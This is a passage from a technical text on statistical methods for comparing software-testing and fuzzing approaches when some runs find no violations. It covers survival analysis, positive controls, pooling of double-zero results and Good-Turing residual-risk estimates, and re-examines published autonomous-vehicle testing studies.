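Leaving out the censored runs makes B look almost three times as fast as A, because only B's two fastest runs remain. Entering ten hours for them makes the methods look similar, because it treats eight of B's runs as if they had found a violation at the ten-hour mark. The bottom row is the right estimate if violations occur at a constant rate, as they do in random sampling, and it shows A to be more than three times as fast as B.

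The figures in the middle row are still useful if they are labelled correctly. When every censored run lasts for the full budget, they are the *restricted mean survival time*, the average time that a fault stays undiscovered within the budget. *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (2023) reports this for fuzzers over ten campaigns of 72 hours each. Presenting this measure as the average time needed to find the fault is a mistake.

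Arcuri and Briand suggest that if two success rates don't differ significantly, researchers could compare the times of the successful runs alone. Here Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.17, which meets that condition, yet the comparison would favour B. With so few runs, a difference can easily be non-significant, so the condition does little to prevent a misleading comparison. They also suggest comparing the success rates at half the budget, which is safer and requires no new runs.

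A *survival curve* uses all the times. It shows the estimated share of runs that would still have no violation at each moment. The *Kaplan-Meier estimator* calculates it by multiplying, at each violation, by the fraction of the remaining runs that did not end there. Suppose five runs of one method go like this:

- One finds a violation after two hours, so the curve falls to 4/5, or 80%.
- The simulator crashes in another after three hours. The curve stays at 80%, but only three runs remain.
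- One finds a violation after five hours, and the curve falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%.
- One finds a violation after six hours, and the curve falls to 53% × 1/2, or 27%.
- The last run reaches the ten-hour limit, so the curve ends at 27%.

The crashed run counts for the three hours it lasted, which is fair only if the crash was unrelated to how near the run was to a violation. If the simulator tends to crash in dense traffic, where collisions are also likely, the curve will make the method look slower at finding violations than it is.

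The *log-rank test* compares two survival curves. At each violation, it calculates the chance that the violation would come from A if the methods were equally good, which is A's share of the runs still going. Adding up these chances gives the number of violations expected from A. In the ten-run example, A had six violations against an expected 3.8, which gives a p-value of about 0.12.

That is only slightly lower than Fisher's 0.17. The gain is much larger when both methods usually succeed. Suppose each makes six runs, and A finds violations after 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 hours. B finds them after 6, 8 and 9 hours, and its other three runs are censored. Fisher's test compares six out of six with three out of six and gives 0.18, while an exact log-rank test gives 0.004.

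When two methods have equal budgets and one finds nothing, taking into account when the other's successes happened doesn't strengthen the evidence for a difference. If one method succeeds in three of ten runs and the other in none of ten, the exact log-rank p-value is 0.21, the same as from Fisher's exact test, regardless of when the three successes happened. Many programs use an approximation that gives 0.07 for the same data.

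The test is also weak when the curves cross. *Magma* (2020) added 118 real bugs that developers had fixed to a set of programs, then ran seven fuzzers on the programs, ten times each for 24 hours and ten times each for seven days. Honggfuzz was faster in the 24-hour campaigns. In the seven-day campaigns, MOPT-AFL triggered 11 more bugs after the first day, and honggfuzz triggered none of those 11. A team should therefore look at the curves as well as the p-value.

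If a program has several faults, the time to the first violation may measure only how quickly a method finds the easiest one. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* avoids this by using target programs with one bug each and stopping a run as soon as the fuzzer triggers it.

### Closeness to a violation

A driving simulator records the positions and speeds of every vehicle, so testers can measure how close each run came to a collision. Two common measures are the minimum distance between vehicles and the minimum time to collision, where time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. Each measure gives one number per run, and testers can compare the methods with a Mann-Whitney test or, if the values are roughly normal, a t-test.

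Comparing a continuous measurement instead of a count of violations can greatly increase power. Suppose a violation is a time to collision below 0.5 seconds, and the lowest value per run is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds. If the average is 0.71 seconds for A and 1.16 for B, then A finds a violation in 30% of runs and B in 5%. At these rates, Fisher's test needed 39 runs per method to reach 80% power. A t-test on the lowest times to collision needs 14. With ten runs per method, the t-test has 66% power and Fisher's test has 9%.

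Measuring how close each run came to a collision also makes a result of zero violations easier to interpret. If B's ten unsuccessful runs all came within 0.6 seconds of a collision, a slightly larger budget might have produced a violation. If none came within five seconds, B was probably searching in the wrong places, or the car handles these scenarios well.

The comparison is unfair if one method was built to minimise the quantity that the testers compare. Suppose method A searches for low times to collision, and method B searches for new driving behaviour. A might reach 0.6 seconds in every run without a violation, while B averages two seconds but finds one collision. A would score much better on average time to collision, despite finding no violations.

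Testers can reduce this bias by choosing a measure that neither method uses, such as how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a crash. Some bias remains, because measures of danger tend to be correlated. When one method optimises closeness, the number of violations should therefore stay the main outcome, with the closeness figures as supporting evidence.

Equal budgets matter here too. A method that executes twice as many tests per run has twice as many chances to record a low value, so its minimum will tend to be lower even if it is no better at choosing tests.

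A low value doesn't always mean danger, either. A car closing a gap of 60 centimetres at one metre per second has a time to collision of 0.6 seconds, and so does one closing 12 metres at 20 metres per second, but the slower car can stop far more easily. An average based on ordinary near misses can also fail to reveal some faults. If the software fails to recognise a pedestrian in one particular coat, small changes to the scenario may never produce a near miss, only a safe stop or a collision at full speed.

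Fuzzing researchers have a coarser measure of closeness. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for testing the software built into devices, records whether each input failed to reach a known bug, reached the faulty code, triggered the bug, or triggered it in a way that the fuzzer detected. These stages show how far an unsuccessful method got, but reaching the faulty code can be much easier than triggering the bug. All seven fuzzers in the *Magma* experiment reached one bug in the encryption library OpenSSL within about ten seconds but took up to 20 hours on average to trigger it.

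### Positive controls

In a positive control, testers run the method on a system with a known fault, using the same budget, simulator and oracle as on the real system. The share of runs that find the fault estimates the method's *detection rate*.

If a method detects a known fault in a fraction d of runs, the chance that n runs all miss an equally hard-to-find fault is (1 − d)^n. Suppose B finds the known fault in 8 of 20 control runs and then finds nothing in ten runs on the real system. At the observed detection rate of 40%, the chance of missing a similar fault all ten times is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. But the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 19% to 64%, and at 19% the chance is 12%. The zero result is fairly good evidence against a fault of this kind, and more control runs would make the strength of that evidence easier to assess. A later section uses the same calculation as a likelihood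 ratio for red-team tests.

If B had found the known fault in none of the 20 runs, its zero on the real system would mean very little.

Testers usually need several known faults, and they shouldn't average the detection rates before using the formula. If B always finds half of the known faults and never finds the other half, its average rate is 50%, and the formula gives a 0.1% chance of missing a fault in ten runs. The true chance is 50% if the real fault is equally likely to be of either kind, because more runs don't help B find the kind it always misses.

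Real detection rates vary almost this much. In Magma's 24-hour campaigns, all seven fuzzers consistently found the same 17 bugs. Together they triggered 43 of the 54 bugs for which the researchers had a triggering input, but no single fuzzer triggered more than 37. A new fuzzer that misses any of the 17 easy bugs probably has something wrong with it, but finding all of them is little evidence of how well it will do on harder ones.

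A control works better the more closely its planted faults resemble the unknown ones. Testers of a driving system could weaken the brakes by 20%, but that fault would affect every emergency stop, while a real fault might appear only when a cyclist crosses at dusk. They could instead plant faults of several sizes and report the detection rate for each, to show how small or rare a fault can be before the method starts to miss it.

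Re-inserting real bugs, as Magma does, makes the controls more realistic, but somebody has already found these bugs, often with similar tools, and the ones still hidden may be harder to find. When no public report contained an input that triggered a bug, the Magma team ran fuzzers to look for one. This makes the set of 54 proven bugs more likely to contain those that fuzzers can find.

The control can also accidentally help the method find the bug. Many fuzzers look for inputs that reach new branches of the code. Marking a planted bug with an ordinary "if" statement creates a new branch exactly where the bug is, which draws these fuzzers to it. Magma records the bug without adding a branch, and the Magma paper recommends repeating campaigns without the recording code to check whether the results change. Developers may also tune their fuzzers to a well-known benchmark, which would raise the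 detection rate there without improving it elsewhere.

Finally, controls can reveal that an oracle fails to detect some violations. One Magma bug makes two parts of an image library use different sizes for the same colour table. The program doesn't crash, and standard error detectors can't detect the problem without a specification of the correct behaviour. A fuzzer could trigger this bug thousands of times and still report zero violations.

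### Pooling over scenarios and studies

Several small experiments together can sometimes show a difference that none of them shows alone. Suppose methods A and B each make five runs on each of four driving systems. A succeeds twice on two of the systems and once on the other two, and B never succeeds. Fisher's test on each system separately gives a p-value of 0.44 where A succeeded twice and 1 where it succeeded once.

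A *stratified exact test* counts the possible arrangements within each system and multiplies the probabilities. If the methods are equally good, the probability that A gets both successes on a system with two is 10/45, or 2/9, and the probability that it gets the only success on a system with one is 1/2. The chance that A gets all six is 2/9 × 2/9 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1.2%, and the two-sided p-value is 0.025.

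Pooling all the runs in one table would give a similar answer here, but pooling can mislead badly when the methods divide their runs differently among the systems. Suppose both methods succeed in 50% of runs on an easy system and 10% on a hard one. A makes 30 runs on the easy system and 10 on the hard one, while B makes 10 on the easy system and 30 on the hard one. A then succeeds in 16 of 40 runs and B in 8 of 40, so A looks twice as good even though the methods are equal on both systems.

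The *Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio* avoids this by comparing the methods within each system before combining the results:

OR = Σ(aᵢdᵢ/Nᵢ) / Σ(bᵢcᵢ/Nᵢ)

For system i, aᵢ and bᵢ are A's successes and failures, cᵢ and dᵢ are B's successes and failures, and Nᵢ is the total number of runs. In the example with unequal runs, the numerator and denominator are both 1.875 + 0.675, so the odds ratio is 1. If B never succeeds on any system, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no finite value, as in a single experiment.

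Pooling works best when one method has a similar advantage on every system. If A is much better on two systems and much worse on two others, the pooled ratio can be close to 1 and hide both differences. In the experiments by Klees and colleagues, AFLFast generally did better than AFL on tools that process program files but had no significant advantage on image-processing programs, so a single pooled figure would describe neither group well.

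#### Whether to include double zeros

Suppose the testers add a fifth driving system and neither method finds anything on it. The stratified test and the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio don't change, because a double zero adds nothing to either calculation. But the average difference in success rates falls from 30 percentage points to 24, because A's six successes now come from 25 runs instead of 20.

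Medical researchers have argued about this for years, because they often combine trials of drugs with rare side effects. Friedrich, Adhikari and Beyene (2007), in *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency*, objected that researchers included double-zero trials when calculating differences in risk but excluded them when calculating ratios, and argued for including them in both. But *Utilization of the evidence from studies with no events in meta-analyses* examined reviews from 2008 to 2011 and found that 45 of the 54 containing double-zero trials left those trials out.

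*Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* argues for including double-zero trials, those with no events in either group, when all the trials are small, since even these may then be an important part of the evidence. It also argues that researchers have an ethical reason to use the data, because patients agreed to take part. To include these trials in an odds ratio, it adds a small constant to each count, equal to one divided by the size of the opposite group. If A has no successes in ten runs and B has none in 30, this gives an odds ratio of exactly 1, whereas adding 0.5 to each count gives 2.9 in A's favour.

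When neither method finds anything on a system, the odds ratio of 1 comes from the correction, and enough such results can outweigh the real data. In the running example, A succeeds in three of ten runs and the other method in none, which gives a corrected odds ratio of 9.8 with an approximate 95% interval from 0.44 to 219. Suppose the testers add five systems on which both methods found nothing in ten runs, add 0.5 to every count, and weight each result by its precision in the usual way. The pooled odds ratio falls to 1.8, and the interval narrows to between 0.37 and 8.4. The new systems contain no information about the ratio, yet including them appears to rule out a large advantage for A.

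The effect can be much smaller in realistic collections of trials. *A comparison of seven random‐effects models for meta‐analyses* simulated trials with rare events and repeated the analysis for three of the models without the double zeros. The results changed perceptibly but not enough to alter any conclusion. With a true odds ratio of 2, the standard model was biased towards no effect by 0.06 on the log scale. Leaving out the double zeros reduced this bias slightly, but it still rounded to 0.06. Double zeros were unusual in that setting and often carried little weight. Excluding them from these models is still probably better, according to the paper.

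However, the statistician Oliver Kuss published simulations in 2015 showing that some models can include double zeros without adding any constant. He recommended beta-binomial models, which use double zeros to help estimate how often event rates are very low. But the answer depends on the assumed pattern of rates, which can't be tested with only a handful of trials.

Ratios need extra care when testing methods are compared. A patient in a drug trial can nearly always have the side effect, but a driving system may have no fault for either method to find, and the ratio of success rates is then undefined. A sensible compromise is to leave double zeros (systems where neither method found a violation) out of the ratios, include them in the average differences, and report how many there were.

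### What the rarest observations show

Böhme's estimate of the chance that the next input reveals something new comes from the *Good-Turing estimator*, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German naval codes, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. If f₁ kinds of behaviour have appeared exactly once in n tests, the estimated chance that the next test reveals a new kind is

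U = f₁ / n

To see why, suppose we remove one test at random. Its behaviour would be new to the remaining tests only if it had appeared exactly once, and the chance of picking such a test is f₁/n. The next test should have about the same chance of showing a new behaviour.

Böhme's *STADS* applies this to a fuzzing campaign in which no input crashed an image library. Each path through the program counted as a kind of behaviour. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was below one in a million. A first crash would be new behaviour, so Böhme uses the chance of a new path as an upper limit on the *residual risk*, the chance that the next input triggers a bug when none has appeared.

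The Good-Turing figure is a weak limit on crashes alone. If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 divided by 63.6 million, about 150 times lower. The Good-Turing figure is higher whenever more than three kinds of behaviour have appeared exactly once. But it covers every kind of new behaviour, so a team can use it to judge whether the campaign is still revealing any.

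Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found another reason the estimate is often too high. When testers count small pieces of code instead of whole paths, one test can reveal hundreds of new pieces. In their example, the 100th test enters a new part of the program and raises the number of pieces seen exactly once to 1,021. Good-Turing then gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reach at least one such piece, of which there are three, so their estimate is 3%.

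The correction worked well on FreeType, a library for displaying fonts. After 24 hours, 425 pieces of code had appeared exactly once, but only 59 tests contained them. Of the same number of further tests, 58 revealed something new. The estimates were much less accurate for bugs. On four programs with real bugs, the average error ranged from about 120 to 3,600 times the true risk with the original estimator, and from about 40 to 350 times with the corrected one.

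An estimate can waste testing time if it is too high and give false reassurance if it is too low. Estimates can be too low for fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs, because the chance of finding something new changes as they learn. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) proposed estimators for such fuzzers. Lee and Böhme tested one of these estimators on eight programs, and its estimates were at least 100 times too low on every program.

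The result also depends on how finely testers divide behaviour into categories. The estimated chance of something new is 100% if every drive counts as unique, because f₁ then equals n, and zero if all drives count as the same. A team has to fix the categories before testing for the estimate to be meaningful.

In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply the formula to reports from people trying out software before its release. This estimates the risk to ordinary users instead of the chance that a fuzzer finds something new. The estimate is conservative only on average, although they call it a conservative upper bound. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53%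 of samples, far below the 95% that people expect of a confidence bound.

Their formula estimates the probability that the next defect report will describe a new defect, not the share of all users who will encounter one. It also divides by the number of defect reports, so it is undefined when users report no defects. Counting every trouble-free session as the same harmless outcome would give an estimate of zero, however few people had tried the software. The rule of three is more useful here because, after 500 independent sessions without a defect, it gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the share of sessions that would have one.

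The Good-Turing estimate is also zero when every kind of behaviour seen in a campaign has appeared at least twice, although something new may still appear. Lee and Böhme replace the zero with 1/n, which avoids claiming certainty but is only a third of the rule-of-three figure. To get a proper bound, a team can freeze its list of known behaviours and run a fixed number of new independent tests. If 3,000 tests show no behaviour outside the list, the team can be 95% confident that the chance of the next test showing one is below 0.1%.

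## Search-based testing of autonomous vehicles

One test in a detailed driving simulator can take tens of seconds to several minutes, so researchers who compare search methods for driving software can run each method only a few times. The comparisons below used three, six or ten runs per method, and in some of them one method found nothing.

### How the search loop works

Most of these methods breed scenarios in rounds. In the cut-in experiment by Sorokin and colleagues, four numbers describe each scenario: the tested car's target speed, the distance at which the other car starts to move over, how long its manoeuvre takes, and the difference between the two speeds. A run starts with 15 scenarios spread across the allowed ranges, then repeats these steps for 2.5 hours:

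1. The simulator runs the driving software in each scenario and records how the vehicles move.
2. A *fitness function* turns each recording into scores for how close the car came to a violation, such as the smallest gap between the two cars.
3. Selection picks parents for the next round, favouring the scenarios with the most dangerous scores.
4. Crossover combines the numbers of two parents, and mutation changes some of them slightly.
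5. The most dangerous of the old and new scenarios survive into the next round.

At the end, the oracle checks every scenario in the run and counts the violations.

The fitness function that guides the search and the oracle that identifies violations both use the simulator's output. Errors in the simulated physics can therefore hide a violation and lead the search away from the region where violations occur. Because the search derives later scenarios from earlier ones, scenarios within a run are not independent, so the run is the independent trial when testers compare methods.

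### A zero that settles one comparison

In the cut-in scenario, six searches in the simple simulator produced no confirmed failures in 3,675 tests. Six searches in the detailed simulator produced 59, 111, 120, 135, 165 and 182 confirmed failures. Every search in the detailed simulator found more failures than every search in the simple one, which statisticians call *complete separation*.

There are 924 ways to choose six runs out of 12. If the two simulators were equally good for finding failures, each set of six would be equally likely to contain the six highest counts. Only two of the sets consist entirely of one simulator's runs, so the exact two-sided p-value is 2/924, or 0.002. Fisher's test on six successes against none gives the same p-value, which is the smallest either test can give with six runs per simulator.

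That calculation does not depend on the 3,675 tests or on how many failures each detailed run had, as long as each had at least one.

The runs also show how large the gap is. A method's true median lies outside the range of six runs only if all six fall on the same side of it, which has a probability of at most 2 × ½^6, or about 3%. With 97% confidence, the median search in the detailed simulator therefore finds between 59 and 182 failures, while the median search in the simple one finds none.

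The same zero result provides almost no evidence about the car's safety. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.08%, but it assumes independent tests, and these tests were not independent because they came from six evolving populations. Treating each of the six runs as a single test gives an upper bound of 39% on the chance that a search in the simple simulator finds anything. Neither bound applies to driving on real roads, because the search deliberately selected dangerous scenarios.

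We can attribute the zero to the simulator because almost nothing else changed between the two sets of searches. Sorokin and colleagues also ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. The two verdicts agreed in 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini, but most of the agreement was on passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. According to the printed figures, at most about a quarter of the failures that appeared in the detailed simulators also appeared in the simple ones.

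The comparison shows that searching in the simple simulator is a poor way to find failures that the detailed simulator reproduces, but it can't show how many of the 772 failures would happen to a real car.

### Recalculating the paper's main comparison

The SimFusion method uses both simulators. A classifier, trained on scenarios that have already run in both, predicts whether the two would give the same verdict on a new one. If it predicts agreement with enough confidence, the scenario runs in the fast simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one.

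Sorokin and colleagues compared SimFusion with searches in each simulator alone and with a *surrogate-assisted* search, which predicts fitness scores and simulates only scenarios whose predicted scores are uncertain. They report that SimFusion found more failures than every alternative in all three case studies, and that all differences were statistically significant with large effect sizes.

They also print the count for every run, so readers can check this. The table compares SimFusion with the best alternative in each case study. The last two columns were recalculated from the printed counts with an exact two-sided rank test and don't come from the paper.

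| Case study | SimFusion, failures per run | Best alternative, failures per run | Effect size (Â₁₂) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 166, 234, 254, 257, 281, 289 | Surrogate: 124, 146, 150, 181, 185, 198 | 0.92 | 0.015 |
| Cut-in | 142, 148, 181, 181, 197, 215 | Detailed simulator: 59, 111, 120, 135, 165, 182 | 0.83 | 0.065 |
| FrenetiX lane change | 37, 39, 45, 47, 47, 48 | Surrogate: 16, 22, 28, 47, 50, 56 | 0.56 | 0.8 |

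Only the first difference is significant at the 0.05 level. In the cut-in scenario, SimFusion's run had the higher count in 30 of the 36 possible pairs. Of the 924 arrangements, 30 (3.2%) give SimFusion at least that large an advantage, so the two-sided p-value is 6.5%. Treating the two equal counts of 181 slightly differently gives 5.8%.

On FrenetiX, SimFusion's average was 20% higher than that of the surrogate-assisted search. The surrogate-assisted search produced the two best runs, but three poor runs pulled its average below SimFusion's. These counts suggest that SimFusion is more consistent, but the effect size is barely above 0.5.

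A one-sided test would explain the claim for the cut-in scenario, with a p-value of about 0.03, but would still give about 0.4 for FrenetiX. Comparing the share of tests that failed, instead of the number of failures, makes both results significant (0.026 and 0.002) but raises the p-value for emergency braking to about 0.6, so neither choice makes all three significant. The replication package contains the complete test results and may explain the discrepancy, for example through a different test or additional data.

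The evidence is much stronger for the broader claim that SimFusion finds more failures than either alternative overall. In the other six comparisons, SimFusion's worst run beat the alternative's best, so each p-value is 0.002. Across all three case studies, SimFusion wins 89 of 108 pairs of runs against the surrogate-assisted search, counting ties as half. A rank test that compares runs only within each case study gives a p-value of about 0.001. The broader claim is probably true, but six runs are too few to show it for each scenario separately.

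Six runs per method are also too few for the experiment that tests why SimFusion works. This experiment compared SimFusion with a version that replaces the classifier with a random choice of simulator. SimFusion's lead in the number of failures found was 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX, and Sorokin and colleagues report both as significant. In emergency braking, SimFusion's runs had an average of 247 and a standard deviation of 44. If the random version varied as much, six runs of each would detect a 17% lead only about a quarter of the time. A lead that reaches significance with so little power is likely to be an overestimate.

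### Many failures of few kinds

Ranking the methods by number of failures also does not show how varied the failures were. Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failures from all methods into clusters with similar speeds, distances and braking, then measured how many clusters each method reached. For emergency braking, the methods rank differently on the two measures.

| Method | Average failures per run | Clusters reached |
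|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator alone | 17 | 23% |
| Detailed simulator alone | 76 | 60% |
| Surrogate-assisted | 164 | 11% |
| SimFusion | 247 | 94% |

The surrogate-assisted search found more than twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone but reached less than a fifth as many clusters. The simple simulator found only a tenth as many failures as the surrogate-assisted search but reached twice as many clusters. A team that wanted examples of different problems would rank the surrogate-assisted search last.

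These percentages also have a small-count problem. Each method has only one figure, with no measure of variation between runs. In the cut-in scenario, SimFusion reached 100% of clusters, the detailed simulator 83% and the surrogate-assisted search 17%. A total of six clusters would give these percentages, in which case SimFusion reached only one more cluster than the detailed simulator. The measure may also favour SimFusion, because the method that contributes the most failures has the most chances to form its own clusters.

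The equal time budgets also exclude the 7.4 hours spent collecting the classifier's training data for emergency braking. Spread over six runs, this raises SimFusion's average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still well below the surrogate-assisted search's 99 seconds. A team that ran SimFusion only once would need 10.4 hours, or about 152 seconds per failure. Searching in the detailed simulator alone takes about 142 seconds per failure and needs no training data. SimFusion's speed advantage therefore depends on reusing the classifier.

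### A zero above a threshold

A zero can also appear because researchers set a high threshold for what they count. In *ROMAN*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Baidu's Apollo driving system against 81 formal rules based on Chinese traffic law. They compared their scenario generator, ROMAN, with two earlier ones, ABLE and LawBreaker. One measure was the share of scenarios in which the car committed more than ten violations.

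| Road layout | ROMAN | ABLE | LawBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction | 42% | 38% | 6% |
| Crossing of one-way roads | 17% | 15% | 2% |
| Crossing of two-way roads | 9% | 5% | 0% |
| Crossing of a one-way and a two-way road | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Chi and colleagues discuss the third row as a representative case and point out that ROMAN's 9% is 80% more than ABLE's 5%. ROMAN's relative lead over ABLE is largest in that row, and is between 11% and 25% in the other three.

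Although LawBreaker's result was 0%, its scenarios at this crossing averaged 4.1 violations each, and 22% had more than six. Its worst scenario had nine, so the 0% appears to be a true zero for this threshold rather than a rounded figure. A threshold of six or eight would have given no zero.

The strength of the evidence for these gaps depends on what counts as a trial. Chi and colleagues used 512 scenarios for this layout and averaged the results of three runs. If each run had 512 scenarios and all of them were independent, ROMAN's 9% and ABLE's 5% would be about 138 and 77 scenarios out of 1,536, and the difference would have a p-value of about 0.00002. A correlation of only 0.008 between scenarios in the same run would raise that p-value above 0.05. The difference between LawBreaker's zero and ABLE's 5% is better supported, because its p-value would still be very small with the same correlation.

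Both ROMAN and ABLE train a model and then draw scenarios from it. Once a model is trained, separate draws may well be close to independent, so hundreds of scenarios can support a claim about that model. A claim about the method must also account for variation between training runs. Three runs of each method can't show a significant difference, because the p-value would be 0.10 even if every run of one method beat every run of the other. ROMAN's lead over ABLE in all four layouts is encouraging, but if each method were equally likely to lead in any layout, one of them would lead in all four 12.5% of the time.

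Unlike LawBreaker, ROMAN also needs training. It trained on 12,800 scenarios that LawBreaker had generated, and training for the two-way crossing took another 4.1 hours. If LawBreaker's 512 scenarios were independent, finding none above the threshold would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.58%, or about 75 such scenarios in 12,800. A team starting from scratch would need to know whether the 12,800 scenarios already contained the extreme ones the team wanted.

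A second zero in the same work is easier to interpret. ABLE produced no violations of the overtaking rules in ten hours, but ROMAN produced some, so Apollo can break those rules in this simulator and the oracle can detect it. At 87 seconds per simulation, ten hours allow for about 410 scenarios, so ABLE's true rate of overtaking violations could still be as high as 0.7% of scenarios.

### Crashes within a few metres

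Failures can occur in such a narrow range of conditions that an ordinary benchmark is unlikely to find them. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, tested autopilots in which a neural network handles nearly everything from camera images to steering. Their method, CCTest, calculates the moment when a car has to switch from waiting to going, then places test cases around that moment. It uses the car's measured braking and acceleration to ensure a safe response exists, so any crash is the autopilot's failure.

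In one set of tests, the autopilot InterFuser had to merge onto a main road at 4 metres per second while another car approached. Li and colleagues ran each test case five times. The table covers the cases with at least 40 metres of clear road after the merge, and its totals are sums of the printed verdicts.

| Other car's starting distance from the merge point | Executions | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
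| 0 m | 65 | 0 |
| 4.2 m | 65 | 20 |
| 5 m | 65 | 3 |
| 7.5 m | 65 | 64 |
| 10 m | 65 | 0 |
| 15 to 40 m | 390 | 1 |

Moving the other car back by 2.5 metres changed the result from a nearly certain crash to no crashes in 65 executions. A tester who tried only distances of ten metres or more would have seen one crash in 455 executions and might have concluded that InterFuser merges well.

Li and colleagues contrast this with the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark that sends an autopilot along set routes through random traffic. The Leaderboard adds ten types of dangerous event, such as a cyclist crossing the road, but none is a merge, so any merging conflict has to arise by chance. Suppose a route contains ten merges, and at each merge the nearest approaching car is equally likely to be anywhere within 100 metres. If a crash occurs only when that car is within a particular five-metre band,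 the chance of no crashes on the route is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To interpret a Leaderboard result with no merging accidents, readers would therefore need to know the number of merges, and preferably the distances.

The two sets of results can't be used to compare accident rates. CCTest places its cases around the most difficult moment, so the share that end in a crash doesn't measure how often crashes happen in everyday driving. The Leaderboard combines avoidable and unavoidable accidents in one score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for every incident. A collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6 even if another driver ran a red light and left no room to stop. The data do support the narrower claim that InterFuser has a merging fault which CCTest can reproduce on demand.

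Some of Li and colleagues' more detailed conclusions rest on very small counts. They call an autopilot's behaviour abnormal if it fails a test case but passes a more difficult one. When merging from a standstill, InterFuser crashed in one of five executions in each of four easier cases, but passed the harder cases all five times. Comparing one crash in five with none in five gives a p-value of 1, and five safe executions are consistent with a crash rate of up to 45%. Each crash is a real failure, because a safe response existed, but it doesn't show that the easier case is more dangerous than the harder one.

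CCTest also produced a misleading near-zero result. InterFuser and another autopilot, MILE, seemed to handle traffic lights almost perfectly because CCTest starts these cases as the light turns yellow. Both autopilots ignored the light and usually got across in time. When Li and colleagues gave them a light that was already red, both drove through it.

### Scoring a method on its own goal

In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) used a design closer to what statisticians recommend. They ran each method ten times on each of six road networks and compared the results using rank tests and effect sizes. Each run lasted three hours on five of the networks and 24 hours on the sixth, for a total of 780 hours across the two methods.

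The EVITA method puts several automated cars on the road together, because two cars that react to each other can crash where pre-programmed traffic wouldn't. It counts an *interaction* whenever a car changes its planned path and something nearby explains the change. It searches for many interactions of different kinds, using as few cars as possible. The rival method, DoppelTest, also uses several automated cars but searches directly for the violations that the oracle counts.

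Cavaleri and colleagues report that EVITA triggered a wider variety of interactions than DoppelTest, and they argue that this makes dangerous behaviour more likely to appear. EVITA triggered a wider variety partly because it searches for interactions and DoppelTest doesn't. A claim that EVITA is better at revealing danger should rest mainly on collisions, which are a fairer measure and, if anything, favour DoppelTest.

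Comparisons of collision totals should also account for the number of cars. Eight cars form 28 pairs that could collide and two cars form only one, so a method that uses more cars has more opportunities for a collision in every scenario. Cavaleri and colleagues also count distinct types of collision, defined by the part of the car struck, the relative speed and the angle. This definition allows 968 types. Its speed bands are ten kilometres per hour wide, so two nearly identical crashes at 49 and 51 kilometres per hour count as different types.

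Testing both collision measures on six road networks takes 12 comparisons, so one method leading consistently across the networks would be more convincing than one or two significant p-values.

The five networks with three-hour runs have no traffic lights, so neither method can produce a red-light violation there. The resulting zeros for both methods carry no information, so they don't belong in a ratio or an average difference.

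### Why more failures found may not mean a safer car

All these comparisons score a method by the violations it produces, but a manufacturer wants the car to be safer after repairs. Zhao and colleagues measure that safety directly, as the probability that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from its operational profile. They compare *mile-based testing*, in which scenarios occur as often as in real driving, with *scenario-based testing*, in which scenarios are chosen deliberately.

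Their simplest model has one fault that causes failures in a fraction q of real scenarios. If at least one test reveals the fault, engineers repair it and the failure rate drops to zero. If no test does, the rate stays at q. After t mile-based tests, the expected failure rate is

q(1 − q)^t

Scenario-based testing divides driving into n types and makes tᵢ tests of type i, each with a chance dᵢ of revealing the fault. The expected failure rate is then

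q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ

If the fault can appear equally in every type, scenario-based testing does better than random driving whenever its tests are more likely to reveal the fault. If the fault is confined to one type, the model gives failure rates for the earlier example of 20 equally tested types. A budget of 10,000 tests allows 500 per type. If the fault affects one scenario in 10,000, the car fails in 10 of every 100,000 scenarios before testing.

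| Share of real driving that belongs to the faulty type | Expected failures per 100,000 after mile-based testing | Expected failures per 100,000 after scenario-based testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 8.8 |

Scenario-based testing is far better in the first row and much worse in the last. The methods tie when the faulty type makes up 1/n of real driving, which is 5% here. (For the case in the last row, the paper's text says that scenario-based testing gives the lower failure rate, but its derivation gives the higher one.)

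The number of violations hardly matters in this model. Once a test has revealed the fault, finding another hundred failures with the same cause does not make the car safer. When there are several faults, how often they cause failures in real driving matters more than how many there are. Repairing 1,000 of the "5,000-year bugs" described earlier prevents as many failures as repairing one fault that appears every five years.

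The model depends on three strong assumptions. The first is that each repair removes the whole fault and adds no new one, which is doubtful when the repair is retraining a neural network. The second is that both methods are equally likely to hit the fault within the faulty type, but a good search has an advantage mainly because it concentrates on the dangerous combinations of speed and distance. The third is that both methods get the same number of tests, although a simulated scenario costs far less than meeting a similar one on the road. Relaxing the last two assumptions would usually favor scenario-based testing.

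The model still supports Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that neither approach is always better, since one counterexample in each direction is enough to show this. A team can't use the model to predict which approach will be better for its own car, because that depends on the unknown fault.

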